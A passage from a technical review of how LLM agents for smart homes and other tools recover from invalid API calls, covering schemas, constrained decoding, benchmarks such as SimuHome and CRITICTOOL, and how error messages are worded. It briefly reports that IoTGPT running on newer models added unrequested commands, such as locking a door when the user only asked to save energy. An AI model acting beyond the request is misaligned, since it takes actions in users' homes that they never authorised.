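It's difficult to say how much retrieving documentation contributed to SAGE's success, because the simpler systems in the comparison also lacked the user's preferences and the photographs. Even with retrieval, GPT-4 Turbo still had failures with API requests.

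The alternative is to put a short summary of every device in the prompt from the start. *Agentic AI Operation of Constrained RESTful Environments* (Jimenez, 2026) describes an agent that does this for devices using CoAP, a lightweight protocol similar to HTTP. At startup, the program fetches a machine-readable description from each device. It condenses each function to one line giving the room, the function's name, whether software can change it or only read it, the unit, and the allowed range. A living-room thermostat, for example, is listed as writable, with a range of 0 to 35 degrees Celsius. The agent then rarely needs to call the tool that lists devices.

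Jimenez reports that this summary cut invalid tool calls from roughly 1 in 3 to fewer than 1 in 20. The improvement is large and the setting is relevant, but the test was very informal. The figures appear in one sentence, with no model, number of calls, list of tasks or definition of an invalid call. They come from an Internet-Draft, an Internet Engineering Task Force working paper that readers are meant to treat as unfinished. The example home has 13 types of device in seven rooms, and Jimenez warns that the summary grows with every device. For large homes, Jimenez recommends including only the relevant rooms, or giving the agent an index and letting it look up the details, which is close to SAGE's approach.

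Prompt space is less of a constraint than it was in 2023, and Wactorz lists a whole building's devices in its prompt. The smallest models still did badly with that list, so providing documentation is not always enough.

### What a schema can guarantee

A schema is a machine-readable description of the arguments that a tool accepts. The usual format is JSON Schema. In the example in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the developer sends Anthropic's API a tool's name, description and schema, and the model replies with the name of the tool and a set of arguments. A definition for a home with two lamps might look like this:

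```json
{
  "name": "set_level",
  "description": "Set a lamp's brightness in percent.",
  "input_schema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "lamp": {"type": "string", "enum": ["living_room", "bedroom"]},
      "level": {"type": "integer", "minimum": 0, "maximum": 100}
    },
    "required": ["lamp", "level"]
  }
}
```

The `enum` field lists the only values allowed for `lamp`. If the schema is only in the prompt, it works as documentation, and the model can ignore it. The wrapper can also check each finished call against the schema and return error text if the call doesn't match. Constrained decoding is stricter because it prevents the model from writing a call that doesn't match the schema.

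At each step, a language model assigns a probability *p*(*t*) to every token *t* in its vocabulary, and the program picks one of them. With constrained decoding, additional software tracks the text written so far and works out which tokens could still lead to an output that fits the schema. It sets the probability of all the others to zero and rescales the rest so that they add up to 1:

*p*′(*t*) = *p*(*t*) / (sum of *p*(*u*) over all allowed tokens *u*)

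Once the model has written `"level":`, it can't open a quotation mark, so it can't send `"50"` as text. It also can't misspell `level` or leave it out. The output will have the right form as long as the program doesn't cut it short and the software enforces every rule in the schema.

A correctly formatted call can still contain the wrong value. Suppose a user asks for the kitchen lamp, but the home has lamps only in the living room and bedroom. Assume each lamp's name is one token, and the model gives `kitchen` a probability of 0.6, `living_room` 0.3 and `bedroom` 0.1. The software removes `kitchen` and rescales the other two to 0.75 and 0.25, so the agent will probably change the light in the living room. Without the constraint, the server would have rejected `kitchen`, and the agent could have told the user that there was no such lamp. A developer can reduce this risk by adding a value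 such as `none` to the list, but the model still has to choose it.

In Chethan's experiment, the share of made-up identifiers fell from 43% to 0% when the allowed values came from the factory's own list of stations. If the software enforces the list, this drop is guaranteed, because every value on the list is real. The result is still useful, since invented stations like `BOND-1` can no longer occur, but it doesn't show that the model always picked the right station.

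Sigdel and Baral (2026), in *Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents*, measured both kinds of mistake in a small pilot. Their agent investigated software faults using logs, settings and code. It read about its tools in ordinary prose in one condition and in JSON Schemas in another. Both descriptions were generated from the same source, so only the format differed. The program checked calls against the schema but didn't constrain what the model wrote.

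Giving the agent schemas seems to have replaced malformed calls with well-formed but useless ones. The average number of invalid calls per run fell from 5.39 to 3.72, but valid calls that did nothing useful rose from 0.93 to 3.03, so the total number of bad calls rose slightly, from 6.3 to 6.8. The agent solved no tasks with or without schemas.

This is weak evidence about stronger agents, because the pilot used eight tasks and one very small model, a compressed version of Qwen2.5 with half a billion weights, which probably couldn't have solved the tasks in any format. The result still shows why a developer shouldn't judge a schema by how many error messages it prevents.

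### Choosing from the home's own list

*Trail* applies the same restriction to a whole home and adds a way to refuse. It uses a decision model, which is a language model that scores a fixed set of options instead of writing free text. The model, JevK5, is derived from the small model Qwen3.5-4B and runs locally. The program uses it to select the room the user means, then a device in that room, then an operation on that device. The options come from the home's current list of devices, so `setBrightness` can appear only if a device has a command of that name.

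Each question also includes the option "none". The program always follows the best real option, but it multiplies the probabilities along the way:

*c* = *p*(room) × *p*(device, given the room) × *p*(operation, given the room and device)

The system refuses the request if *c*, the product of the probabilities of its choices, is below 0.27. For example, it accepts three choices at 0.8 each, which give 0.51, but refuses three at 0.6, which give 0.22. Any probability assigned to "none" lowers the product, so a request for a missing device should be refused. Ordinary code handles most numbers. It copies "40%" from the request, calculates the target for "2 degrees cooler" from the current temperature, and rejects values outside the device's range.

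The researchers compared this with Qwen3.5-4B writing complete commands, both with a prompt alone and after training on about 22,000 requests. The Trek-Base test uses familiar homes and reworded HomeBench requests. The Trek-Robust test changes the home or how it is presented to the system. A request counts as correct only if every action in it is right.

| Test | Trail | Qwen3.5-4B, trained | Qwen3.5-4B, prompt only |
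|---|---|---|---|
| Trek-Base | 86.2% | 89.7% | 49.5% |
| Trek-Robust, all | 85.3% | 69.8% | 45.1% |
| Commands in another vendor's style or renamed | 91.5% | 60.0% | 30.5% |
| Needed function hidden or unconfirmed | 88.5% | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| Answer depends on the device's current state | 99.5% | 47.0% | 47.5% |
| Up to about 1,000 operations in the home | 90.5% | 95.0% | 55.0% |
| New home | 68.5% | 67.0% | 55.5% |
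| Device lacks the operation or has a new one | 67.0% | 62.0% | 37.5% |

The row for renamed commands is the best evidence here on why models get names wrong in smart homes. The trained model had learned to write HomeBench's commands, and its accuracy was far lower when, for example, `set_brightness` became `set_level`. Trail did well because it read the new name from the home's list. VCU-LLM, another small system that selects operations from the list, also did well on these requests, at 87.5%. It got only 50.5% of Trek-Robust right overall, so choosing from a list fixes the naming problem but doesn't make a system good at everything else.

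Other parts of Trail's lead have different causes. Its near-perfect score on requests that depend on the current state comes from doing the arithmetic in code. The confidence threshold matters when the needed function is hidden or unconfirmed, because the right answer is then to refuse. The comparison includes neither a frontier model nor a model with constrained decoding, so it's unclear how much of Trail's lead would remain against either.

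Trail's own errors mostly come from misinterpreting what the user wants. It got 99.4% of HomeBench's original, fully specified requests right, but only 70.3% when the user implied a goal without naming the appliance, for example by saying the kitchen was too bright. In one example, the living room was at 21°C and the user asked for it to be "a bit warmer". The expected setting was 22°C, but Trail chose 26°C, which is within the thermostat's range.

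## How often does returning the error text lead to a corrected request?

Rivkin and colleagues say that SAGE's agent "can often react and correct the API request", but they based this on experience with the system and published no count of failed requests or corrections.

They also report that Claude 2.1 failed to recover from its mistakes even when it received detailed error logs and debugging hints. Most of those mistakes, according to the failure counts, were wrong formats and wrong tools, not faulty API requests. This case therefore shows that error text is of little use to a model that can't follow the rules of the loop, but it is weak evidence about whether such a model could replace `setBrightness` with `setLevel`.

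### Recovery during explicit commands

SimuHome comes closest to giving a rate for smart homes. Its Matter-based simulator models 17 types of device and enforces the order of commands, so an air conditioner must be on before its fan speed can be set. The benchmark has 600 episodes, each with one request in one prepared home. There are 50 episodes in each of 12 categories: feasible and impossible versions of questions about the home, vague complaints ("It feels sticky"), explicit commands and three kinds of scheduling. To succeed at a feasible explicit command, the agent must leave every target device in exactly the right state. It must also have looked up the devices in the room, which rules out lucky guesses.

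In the March 2026 version, Seo and colleagues tested 18 models. On feasible explicit commands, Llama 4 Maverick succeeded in 88% of episodes, GPT-5.1 in 86% and GPT-4.1 in 84%. The researchers also examined the tool calls of four models and found that in over 40% of successful episodes, the agent had recovered from an invalid call. They concluded that the agents adapted to the error messages rather than relying on prior knowledge of Matter.

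The 40% is a share of successes, not a recovery rate, but it allows a rough estimate of one. If it applied to GPT-4.1, which succeeded in 42 of the 50 episodes, about 17 of those successes would have included a recovery. Even if GPT-4.1 also made an invalid call in all eight failed episodes and never fixed it, it would have recovered in 17 of the 25 episodes with an invalid call, or 68%.

The share of calls that were wrong may also be much lower than 40%. If an episode takes five calls and each has a 10% chance of being invalid, the chance of at least one invalid call is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. Even a fairly reliable agent would therefore need to recover from an error in many of its episodes.

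It's harder to say how much the error text contributed, because Seo and colleagues never ran the same episodes without it. After a rejected call, an agent in SimuHome can inspect the device's structure or search the Matter documentation, and its prompt encourages it to do both when unsure. A bare "failed" might have been enough to make it do so. A controlled comparison would run the same model on the same episodes twice, once with the full message and once with only a notice that the call had failed.

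Error text didn't make up for a weak model. Llama 3.2 3B completed only 4% of the feasible explicit commands, though it worked in the same simulator as the other 17 models.

### Scheduling and self-review

For scheduled tasks, the agent in SimuHome mostly relies on one tool, `schedule_workflow`, which takes a start time and a list of commands. The simulator confirms that the schedule is registered but doesn't check the commands. If one fails at the set time, the agent receives no error. Seo and colleagues chose this design because a real platform can't fully check a future command either, since the state of the home may change before the command runs. In the prompt, they warn the agent that a success response doesn't guarantee that every step will work.

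GPT-4.1 did much worse here. It succeeded in 50% of feasible episodes that required acting at a set time, 46% of those that required timing an action relative to when another device finished, and 34% of those that required coordinating the running times of several devices. The missing error text is probably one reason, but scheduling is also harder in itself. Of GPT-4.1's 85 failures on these tasks, 34 were device-control errors, such as a wrong command or a skipped step, many of which immediate feedback might have exposed. Another 21 were miscalculated times, which an API would normally accept.

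Seo and colleagues used these 85 failures to compare two ways of prompting a correction. In the self-review experiment, the simulator woke the agent every five minutes until the scheduled time. At each check, the agent could list its schedules, inspect the home and cancel anything that looked wrong. After the commands had run, the simulator prompted the agent to check the home once more but did not report whether the commands had worked.

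In the other experiment, the simulator checked at the scheduled time whether the devices matched the goal. If they didn't, a second language model playing the user sent the agent a message like "The device you scheduled is not in the expected state", and the agent tried again.

| Task | Initial failures | Recovered after self-review | Recovered after a failure notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at a set time | 25 | 2 (8%) | 15 (60%) |
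| Act in relation to another device finishing | 27 | 5 (19%) | 15 (56%) |
| Coordinate several devices | 33 | 0 (0%) | 22 (67%) |

Overall, the agent recovered from 8% of its failures by reviewing its own work and from 61% after a notice that the result was wrong. The notice didn't identify the faulty command or suggest a fix, and the agent could already read the state of every device during self-review, so the improvement came from learning that it had failed. Self-review probably fails so often because the agent checks its plan against the same misunderstanding that produced it. If it has miscalculated when the dishwasher will finish, a schedule set for that time will look correct.

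Seo and colleagues point out that the 61% is an upper bound on what timely feedback could achieve in a real home. Their simulator could report the failure only because it had access to the goal. A real platform can detect that a lamp is off, but not that the user wanted it on at 6:10. The second attempt may also have been easier than the first, since an agent notified of the failure at the scheduled time may be able to switch the device directly without calculating anything. Some of the failed tasks might also have succeeded on a simple rerun, which the researchers didn't test.

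A failure notice helped much less when the request was a vague complaint. When the simulated user answered each failure with "Incorrect. Please review and try again", GPT-4.1's success rate rose from 44% to 54%, so it recovered from about five of 28 failures. GPT-4.1 often set lamps to fade to the new level over two or three seconds, but the simulator checked the brightness immediately, so in some of the 28 cases the user told it to correct a command that would have worked. With a three-second delay before the check, the original success rate would have been 62%.

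In a separate run, the agent could ask the user for clarification, and its success rate rose to 50%. It asked in only 10 of the 28 failed cases, even though the prompt encouraged it to ask when unsure.

### Trying commands in a virtual home first

Seo and colleagues suggest that an agent could run its schedule in a sped-up simulation before committing to it, and revise the schedule if something goes wrong. They haven't tested this, but another system already does something similar for device commands. Yu, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging LLMs for Efficient and Personalized Smart Home Automation*, describe IoTGPT, an agent for SmartThings. It handles a request in these steps:

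1. The model splits the request into subtasks, such as "dim the sleep light".
2. It writes the commands for each subtask, using the relevant parts of the SmartThings documentation.
3. The program runs the commands on simulated copies of the home's devices and checks the logs for errors.
4. If it finds one, it returns the error message to the model and asks it to revise only the faulty part.
5. If errors remain after a set number of rounds, for example three to five, the program explains the commands to the user and asks for help.

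The agent can therefore make and fix its mistakes before it affects any real device. This works only for mistakes that cause an error in the simulation, so it would not catch a valid command sent to the wrong lamp.

Yu and colleagues tested IoTGPT on 97 tasks in a virtual home with 26 devices. Most of the tasks came from the test sets for SAGE and for Sasha, an earlier smart-home agent. They ran the tests with GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.5, and switched off the step that involves the user. IoTGPT completed up to 84% of the tasks on its first pass, depending on the model. It succeeded more often than SAGE and Sasha, and fewer of its tasks contained a command that broke the rules of the SmartThings API.

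These results don't measure how well the correction loop works. Yu and colleagues don't report how many commands failed in the simulation or how many of those the model fixed. They tested versions of IoTGPT without subtask splitting and without its memory of earlier subtasks, but not without the correction loop. The comparison with SAGE doesn't isolate the loop's effect either, because SAGE also returns error text to its agent.

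IoTGPT's success rate was lower with GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash than with GPT-4o. Yu and colleagues attribute this to unrequested commands that the newer models added, such as locking the door when the user only wanted to save energy. Returning error text doesn't help in these cases because the commands are valid and produce no errors.

### Counts of corrected calls from other tools

Counts of individual corrections are available only for tools outside the home. In *ToolReflection*, Polyakov, Alimova and colleagues (2025) trained small open models to correct their own API calls. They collected the error messages from a model's mistakes and built training examples that each contained a wrong call, the resulting message and the correct call.

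One of their tests has 89 requests for five tools: unit conversion, time conversion, locations, nutrition and flight schedules. The model, based on Vicuna-13B from 2023, had three attempts at each request. In the harder version, the tool descriptions contained no example of a call. The table shows the percentage of requests it got right on its first attempt and by its last.

| Training | With examples: first / last | Without examples: first / last |
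|---|---|---|
| Tool calls only | 72.9 / 72.9 | 40.4 / 40.4 |
| Tool calls and corrections | 72.9 / 72.9 | 44.9 / 62.9 |

Without correction training, the model did no better with two more attempts, although it received error text for most of its failures. With correction training, it eventually completed 16 of the 49 requests (33%) that it had first failed in the harder test. So a small model trained mainly on examples of correct calls doesn't necessarily learn to use error messages. Neither model improved after its first attempt when the descriptions included examples, perhaps because the examples had already prevented the mistakes that an error message could have fixed.

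In the harder test, the trained model corrected 93% of calls that the program couldn't parse or that used an invented tool name. It corrected 57% of errors with invented, missing or wrongly typed arguments, and 46% of errors with wrong values. It never recovered once it started producing meaningless text. `setBrightness`, an invented operation name, would be closest to the first group.

The model could not have avoided some of the errors by reading the documentation alone. The unit converter accepted `Pa` but not `Pascals`, and the model learned this from the reply. In another test, a user wanted a Chuck Norris joke about music. The call suggested in the documentation returned a 404 error, and the model switched to the tool's search function and found a joke. Polyakov and colleagues argue that with documentation like this, correcting the call after an error is the only workable approach.

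The results were much worse when each call depended on the one before. On 100 such tasks, LLaMA 7B, a smaller model with correction training, got 12 right without a correction and 5 after one. In another 28, it received error text but failed to correct the call. It failed 45 without receiving any error text, and the remaining 10 ended in fatal errors.

Excluding fatal errors, returning the error text led to a successful correction in 5 of 33 cases (15%). In all 28 of the other cases, the model recognised the error but did not correct it. Sometimes it gave up, but more often it wrote a new call and then invented the tool's reply, which left the wrapper unable to read the call.

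### Planted errors and a model's own errors

In *CRITICTOOL*, Huang, Fang and colleagues (2025) measured these two abilities separately. They first ran four models on existing tests of tool use and checked how often each recovered from its own errors. GPT-4o recovered in 54% of cases on one test, but in only 17% to 29% on the other three. The other models mostly did worse.

The researchers then built a larger test from planted errors. Each case has a request, a list of tools and the first steps of a solution. In most of the cases where the model is at fault, the last step contains a mistake, followed by the tool's reply. The model writes the next step, and the test checks whether it identifies the mistake and whether it produces the correct call. The table shows both scores out of 100, with identification before the slash and correction after it.

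| Mistake in the last call | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real but unsuitable tool | 23 / 59 | 10 / 56 | 19 / 41 |
| Invented tool | 98 / 70 | 93 / 66 | 97 / 55 |
| Missing or surplus argument | 80 / 93 | 93 / 91 | 98 / 89 |
| Wrong argument value | 86 / 90 | 94 / 91 | 93 / 83 |

The calls in the top row mostly returned no error, because a tool can accept its arguments even when it is the wrong tool for the task. The other mistakes often produced an explicit error message. The models usually identified the mistake when they received such a message and rarely did otherwise. This agrees with SimuHome's finding about self-review, although the models and tasks are different.

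GPT-4o scored around 90 for planted argument errors but recovered from few of its own, partly because the kinds of error differed. On one of the original tests, 70 of GPT-4o's 76 classified errors were choices of an unsuitable tool, which often return no error message. A model's own mistakes also tend to come from gaps in its knowledge, which remain at the next attempt. But GPT-4o generated many of the planted errors by imitating typical mistakes, so the model under test may already have known the right answer.

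The scoring is also lenient, because a text argument earns partial credit if its meaning is close to the expected value. A device API would reject `brightness` if the correct word was `level`. Huang and colleagues' correction scores are therefore best read as an upper estimate for device calls.

After errors from the tool's environment, such as timeouts, the test required models to resend the same call. GPT-4o did so in only 21% of cases and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 38%.

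### Newer agents

The models in these two studies are old by 2026 standards, and newer agents seem to recover more often. None of the following results come from household devices.

*LH-Bench* (2026) includes 96 runs in which coding agents turned designs from Figma, a web-design tool, into working code. Most of the errors were failed tool calls, such as timeouts, missing files and refused permissions. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,259 runs of agents that operate websites and desktop programs. Two language models marked the errors, and three researchers checked every one.

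| Study | Agent or model | Errors | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| *LH-Bench*, coding | Codex with GPT-5.2 | 273 | 74% |
| | Claude Code with Opus 4.6 | 152 | 71% |
| | Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 165 | 64% |
| Duan and colleagues, desktop and browser | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 343 | 66% |
| | Kimi K2.5 | 271 | 61% |
| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 588 | 46% |
| Duan and colleagues, web only | GPT-5 | 201 | 33% |

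The improvement from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Sonnet 4.5 is fairly convincing because both worked on the same set of tasks. Sonnet 4.5 also made about one error per run instead of two. GPT-5's low figure isn't comparable with the others because GPT-5 worked on different tasks in a different agent program. The records of its runs also contain no screenshots, so the annotators may have missed some recoveries.

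Many of the errors in the desktop and browser runs didn't come with error text. In one run, the agent typed a departure airport into the browser's address bar, saw the result on the screen and went back to the airline's site. In 172 of the 725 recoveries, the agent gave no clear sign of noticing the error and solved the problem by carrying on. An agent that controls a lamp through an API has no screen, so it has fewer chances to notice a mistake by accident.

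The recovery rate also depends heavily on the kind of error. The coding agents recovered from over 85% of errors that came with structured messages like those from a compiler, but from only 17% of those with ambiguous signals about configuration.

*Agent-Diff* (2026) is closer to device control, since its agents write code that calls the APIs of business software. With documentation, they recovered from 55% of execution errors, in which the agent had usually called the right part of the API but the call failed. Documentation raised the recovery rate for wrong arguments by 21 percentage points, so an error message seems more useful when the agent can look up the correct form. Agents never recovered when they hadn't attempted part of a task, with or without documentation.

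The correction rate can vary even for one model and one error message. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) tested 13 open models in *Same Error, Different Recovery* and found that the same feedback can lead to different next steps depending on where it appears in the conversation.

### What several retries can add

A loop can return error text more than once, so a modest chance of repair may still add up to a high success rate. Let *p* be the chance that the first attempt succeeds, and *r* the chance that a retry fixes a failed request. The request still fails after *k* retries only if the first attempt fails, with probability 1 − *p*, and every retry fails too, with probability (1 − *r*)ᵏ. The chance of success is therefore:

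*S*(*k*) = 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*)ᵏ

If an agent gets 70% of requests right on the first try and fixes half of the remaining failures at each retry, its success rate rises to 85% after one retry (1 − 0.3 × 0.5) and 92.5% after two.

The formula assumes that retries are independent, so that a request that has already failed three times is as likely to be fixed on the next retry as one that has failed once. This is rarely true, because the easy errors disappear after the first retry and the rest are harder or impossible to fix. The last column of the table shows a more realistic case. For two thirds of the initial failures, the agent has a 75% chance of fixing the request on each retry. It has no chance of fixing the others, either because the error is permanent or because no error text comes back.

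| Retries | *r* = 10% | *r* = 50% | *r* = 75% for two thirds of failures, 0% for the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.0% | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 1 | 73.0% | 85.0% | 85.0% |
| 2 | 75.7% | 92.5% | 88.8% |
| 3 | 78.1% | 96.3% | 89.7% |
| 10 | 89.5% | almost 100% | 90.0% |

The last two columns are identical after one retry because the average chance of repair is 50% in both. After that, the more realistic agent gains very little and can never get past 90%. A developer who measured only the first retry would badly overestimate how much the next nine retries help.

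Polyakov and colleagues' harder test shows the same problem with real numbers. Their trained model went from 44.9% to 62.9% in two retries, so *r* was about 18%, and the formula predicts 91% after nine retries. But 12% of the requests had ended in a wrong call that returned no error, and a loop that retries only after an error would never retry those. The model therefore couldn't have got past 88%, however many retries it had.

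Most published recovery rates count errors that the agent fixed after any number of attempts, so they can't be used as *r* for a single retry. They are still useful for estimating how much correction matters in longer tasks. If a job takes five calls and each has a 90% chance of success, the agent completes the whole job 59% of the time. If it also recovers from 60% of its failed calls, each call succeeds 96% of the time, and the agent completes the job 82% of the time.

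## What must the error text say for the model to repair the request?

Ordinary programming habits often strip out the useful part of an error message before it reaches the model. In a reply like jla's 422, the details that locate the fault are in the body. Python programmers commonly call `raise_for_status`, which turns any error code into an exception whose message has the code and its standard phrase but not the body. If the wrapper copies only that message into the tool result, the model receives only "422 Unprocessable Entity".

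ZenML's *Improving Error Handling for AI Agents in Production* describes how this happened at Fewsats, whose software lets agents buy and manage internet domain names. An agent from the coding platform Replit kept sending contact details with a single `name` field, although the API required `first_name` and `last_name` and the documentation showed the correct format. The server's reply listed both missing fields, but Fewsats' code dropped the body, so the agent tried one random variation after another. The developers first tried to fix this with better prompts and more documentation. What worked was passing on the body, after which the agent split the name correctly and carried on. This is one anecdote with no counts, but the repair takes only a few lines:

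```python
response = requests.post(url, json=request_body)
if not response.ok:
    return f"Error {response.status_code}: {response.text}"
return response.text
```

Some libraries make it easier than others to lose the response body. According to Accenture's *error handling*, a guide to the company's own agent software, synchronous Python code can get the body from the exception. With aiohttp, a library for handling many requests at once, the exception has only the status and headers, so the wrapper must read the body before raising the exception. Ready-made platforms can also omit error details. In *Getting detailed error messages when AI Agent tools fail*, Agustin_Pezzani asked how to get these details to an agent in n8n, a workflow-automation program. The reply was to turn on two options for web requests, one named "Never Error".

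### How Home Assistant and MCP pass errors on

Home Assistant's code from early 2025 treats input-validation failures like any other exception in a tool. If the model's arguments don't fit the tool's schema, the tool result contains the exception's type in one field and its message, if any, in `error_text`.

How useful the error text is depends on whoever wrote the exception. In an April 2026 log posted in the forum thread *Local LLM*, a small Llama model tried to start a media player with a tool called `HassCallService` and got the error `Tool "HassCallService" not found`. The message showed that the name was wrong but didn't list the tools that existed.

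Home Assistant can also offer its tools to outside agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting language models to software. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the current specification, sorts failures into two groups.

| | Protocol error | Tool execution error |
|---|---|---|
| Covers | Unknown tool, malformed request, server error | API failure, invalid argument, broken business rule |
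| Format | Separate error reply with a numeric code | Ordinary tool result marked `isError: true` |
| Does the model see it? | The client may show it | The client should show it |

The client here is the program that runs the model. *Input Validation Errors as Tool Execution Errors* (fredericbarthelet, 2025) proposed the change that gave invalid arguments a clear place in the right-hand column. The earlier wording put "invalid arguments" in one group and "invalid input data" in the other. The proposal's example is a flight-booking tool that rejects dates in the past. A schema can require the format dd/mm/yyyy but not a future date, so the model may learn of that rule only from the error. fredericbarthelet reports that the coding program Cursor would typically send a date in 2024 and repeat the same request three times, because the reason for the rejection never reached the model.

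*Errors*, a guide to the Model Context Protocol's TypeScript software, recommends reporting a bad argument as a tool error with a message that names the fix, rather than as a protocol error, which "the model never sees". The software also converts nearly every exception inside a tool into a tool error.

Because of these two groups, the same mistake by the model can be reported differently depending on how the server defines its tools. If the server offers every device command as a separate tool, `setBrightness` is an unknown tool, and the client may hide the error from the model. If the server offers one general tool, such as `send_command`, that takes the command's name as an argument, `setBrightness` is an invalid argument, and the client should show the error. The specification's reason for the difference is that models are less likely to recover from protocol errors. Huang and colleagues'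 results with planted errors only partly support this. GPT-4o did worse with invented tools than with missing or surplus arguments, but it could still correct many of them.

Agent frameworks add their own error handling. Woo and colleagues list several examples, including OpenAI's Agents SDK, which turns an exception into a message using a function the developer can replace, and a Google plugin that retries a failed tool up to three times with added guidance. In October 2026 they looked for controlled evaluations of these handlers and found none.

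### Four messages about the same failed command

*Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop* (Ray and Goyal, 2026) reports the most direct experiment on the wording of error messages. It used 50 small text-adventure games generated with the program TextWorld, each with three rooms, four objects and a goal that took two steps. The model wrote a plan of up to four commands, and the program ran it from the start of the game. If the plan failed, the model received a message and could try again, with at most four calls to the model per game. The experiment tested compressed versions of two open models, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B and Llama 3.1 8B.

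In one game, Qwen's plan was to go east, open a chest and take a spork. The chest was already open, so the game rejected the second command. The researchers compared four ways of reporting such a failure:

- The raw message was "Command 1 is not admissible in the current game state." (The program counts from zero.)
- A JSON record contained a label for the type of failure, the position of the bad command and the command itself, `open chest`.
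- A prose message contained the position, the bad command and a list of up to 12 commands that the game would accept at that point.
- A JSON record contained the same information as the prose message, plus the label.

The accepted commands included `take spork from type 4 chest`. When Qwen received the full JSON record, it put that command into its next plan and won.

The table shows how many of the 50 games each model won. The recovery columns, calculated from the published counts, show the number of games won after the first call as a share of those not won on the first call.

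| Message after a failure | Qwen: won | Qwen: recovered | Llama: won | Llama: recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 14 | 14% | 8 | 5% |
| Position and bad command, JSON | 18 | 18% | 9 | 2% |
| With valid commands, prose | 35 | 63% | 29 | 52% |
| With valid commands, JSON | 36 | 66% | 29 | 51% |

Almost all of the improvement came from the list of valid commands. Adding it to the JSON record raised the success rate by 36 percentage points for Qwen and 40 for Llama. Prose did about as well as JSON but required slightly more calls. The full record's improvement over the raw message was statistically significant, with 95% intervals of 28 to 60 points for Qwen and 28 to 56 for Llama.

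The raw message already included the position of the fault, and every retry prompt included the rejected plan, so the shorter JSON record gave the models almost no new information. The experiment also had no message like a bare "422", which gives no position. Its results therefore don't show that the position of a fault is worthless.

More attempts didn't make up for a poor message. On a subset of 15 games, Qwen won four with raw messages and Llama won two, whether they had four, six or eight calls. With the full record and eight calls, Qwen won 12 and Llama won 11. In the retry formula, this means the chance of a repair after a raw message had fallen to about zero by the fourth call.

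Listing valid alternatives removed invalid commands more reliably than it produced good plans. Qwen lost 36 games with raw messages, and 35 of them ended in an invalid command. It lost 15 with the prose list, and only 2 ended that way. The game accepted the other 13 plans, but they didn't reach the goal. A device agent could likewise replace `setBrightness` with a command the lamp accepts and still set the wrong level.

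The list of commands probably helps more in these games than it would elsewhere. When a goal takes two steps and the message lists at most 12 commands, the next correct move may well be among them. The list can also reveal something about the state of the game, such as that the spork is in the chest. Ray and Goyal didn't test longer lists or different orderings.

### When the raw error did just as well

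Prokopiou, Aidinis and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives Recovery in Agentic Text-to-Cypher?*, got a very different result with database queries. Cypher is the query language of Neo4j, a database that stores data as linked records. A query has to use the database's own names for record types, links and properties, so models make mistakes much like the `setBrightness` one.

The LAST-CQ system turns a question into a query and checks it in two ways. It has the database plan the query without running it, which exposes invalid syntax, and then runs it for a single row, which exposes queries that return nothing. If either check fails, a model rewrites the query, with up to two rounds of checks and corrections. In the full system, a program compares the failed query with the database's schema, and another call to the model turns any violation found into a hint. In the comparison, the correcting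 model received the raw database error instead.

Six models wrote queries for 2,471 questions, and 1,917 of their queries needed correction. Averaged across the models, the corrected query returned exactly the expected data in 20.9% of cases with the hints and 19.9% with the raw errors. With the hints, the rate was one to two and a half points higher for four models, unchanged for GPT-4o mini, and lower for DeepSeek (17.9% against 20.2%). Prokopiou and colleagues conclude that a correction loop helps because it detects the failure and tries again, not because the feedback is sophisticated. This is consistent with Seo and colleagues' failure notices, which helped without identifying the fault.

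LAST-CQ reports a recovery rate of 91.7%, but it counts any query that returns data as recovered, and the exact-match figures show that the data were often wrong. It also did not include a condition in which the model learned only that the query had failed, so its results can't show how much the raw error itself contributed.

The results most likely differ because LAST-CQ's correcting model had the database schema in its prompt in both conditions. It could already look up the valid names, so a hint containing one of them added little. The models in TextWorld got the list of valid commands only from the error message.

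The raw errors may also have been more informative. In one published example, the database rejected a query because `YEAR()` is not a Cypher function. The error identifies the faulty word and the kind of fault, and a model that has seen Cypher in training may well know the alternative, `date(r.date).year`. "Command 1 is not admissible" doesn't explain what is wrong with the command, and a model could not have learned from training that this particular chest is called "type 4 chest".

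Another possibility is that the hints rarely had a chance to help. Only 239 of the 1,917 failures had an error that the researchers could classify. Many of the others were probably queries that ran and returned nothing, which produces no error. If so, the two conditions were nearly identical for most of the test, and a benefit for queries with an error message would barely show in the averages. Among the 239, LAST-CQ recovered 88% of the queries that violated the schema and 49% of those with runtime errors, but only one of 13 with a type mismatch and none of the 31 with pure syntax errors.

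*CYGNET* (Tomczak, 2026) helps decide between these two studies because it also concerns Cypher but varies the error message while keeping the schema summary the same. Five Google models had up to three attempts to repair each of 98 broken queries. With the raw database error, they produced a query that passed the structural checks 75.1% of the time on average. This rose to 87.6% with a prose message that also contained valid names and "did you mean" suggestions, and to 89.0% with the most elaborate prompt, which included selected parts of the schema and a record of earlier attempts.

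Prokopiou and colleagues cite this study in support of their own because plain prose did nearly as well as the elaborate prompt. But the raw error did clearly worse than the prose. Tomczak's figures are closer to Ray and Goyal's on this point, since the content of the message mattered and its format made little difference.

The size of the benefit is less certain. Gemma 4 31B rose from 44.9% to 75.5%, and without it the average gain falls from 12.5 to about 8 points. Tomczak also attributes the differences between prompts mainly to whether the models returned their answers in the required format, not to how well they repaired the Cypher. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest model in the test, repaired 92.9% even with raw errors.

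The three studies suggest that listing valid alternatives in the error message helps most when they don't appear elsewhere in the model's prompt, and that strong models need the list less. The evidence on strong models is limited, though, because Ray and Goyal tested only small models.

### What tool servers actually return

*Can MCP Clients Decide What to Do After Failure?* (Mehan, 2026) examined how much information real MCP servers provide when a call fails. Mehan randomly sampled 54 code repositories from the public registry of MCP servers. Fifteen advertised a server on the internet, and ten of those servers could be reached. Mehan caused 21 harmless failures on them by calling tools that didn't exist and sending arguments of the wrong type or with impossible values. One failure turned out to be due to a missing login.

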